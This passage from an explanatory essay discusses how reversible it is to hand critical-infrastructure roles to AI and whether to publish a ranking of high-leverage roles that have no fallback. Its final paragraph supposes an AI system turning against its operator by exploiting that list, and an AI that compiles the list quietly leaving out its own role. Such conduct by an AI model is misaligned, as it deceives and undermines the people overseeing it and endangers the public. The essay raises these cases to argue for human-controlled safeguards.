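The two sides disagree mainly about whether delegation would stay reversible in practice, which is also the question for Sienicki and Sienicki. Substitution time measures this for a single role. In the invented town, training new repair-crew dispatchers takes a month while some of the former ones can still teach, but it might take years once they have all died or forgotten the work. That change would cause no outage, so the town would learn of it only by trying to train someone.

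### Who should see the ranking

A detailed ranking of the AI roles with the highest leverage and no fallback would also save an attacker a year's work. Keeping it secret offers only partial protection, since the red teams in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* worked from public data.

Infrastructure agencies usually publish general findings and restrict the details, as the Department of Homeland Security does with its regional resilience reports. A 2002 US law also exempts security information that companies voluntarily give the department from public-records requests. As a result, a neighbouring utility may not learn that it shares a weakness. Publishing the method with invented examples avoids most of the danger of disclosure and still lets other organisations repeat the analysis.

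When AI systems fill the ranked roles, the attacker could also be one of those systems. If a company keeps its list of untested fallbacks on a shared drive that its AI systems can read, a system that turned on its operator would know which roles to use. If an AI system compiles the list, it could leave out its own role. It is safer for people to draw up the final list and keep it where none of the ranked systems can read it.
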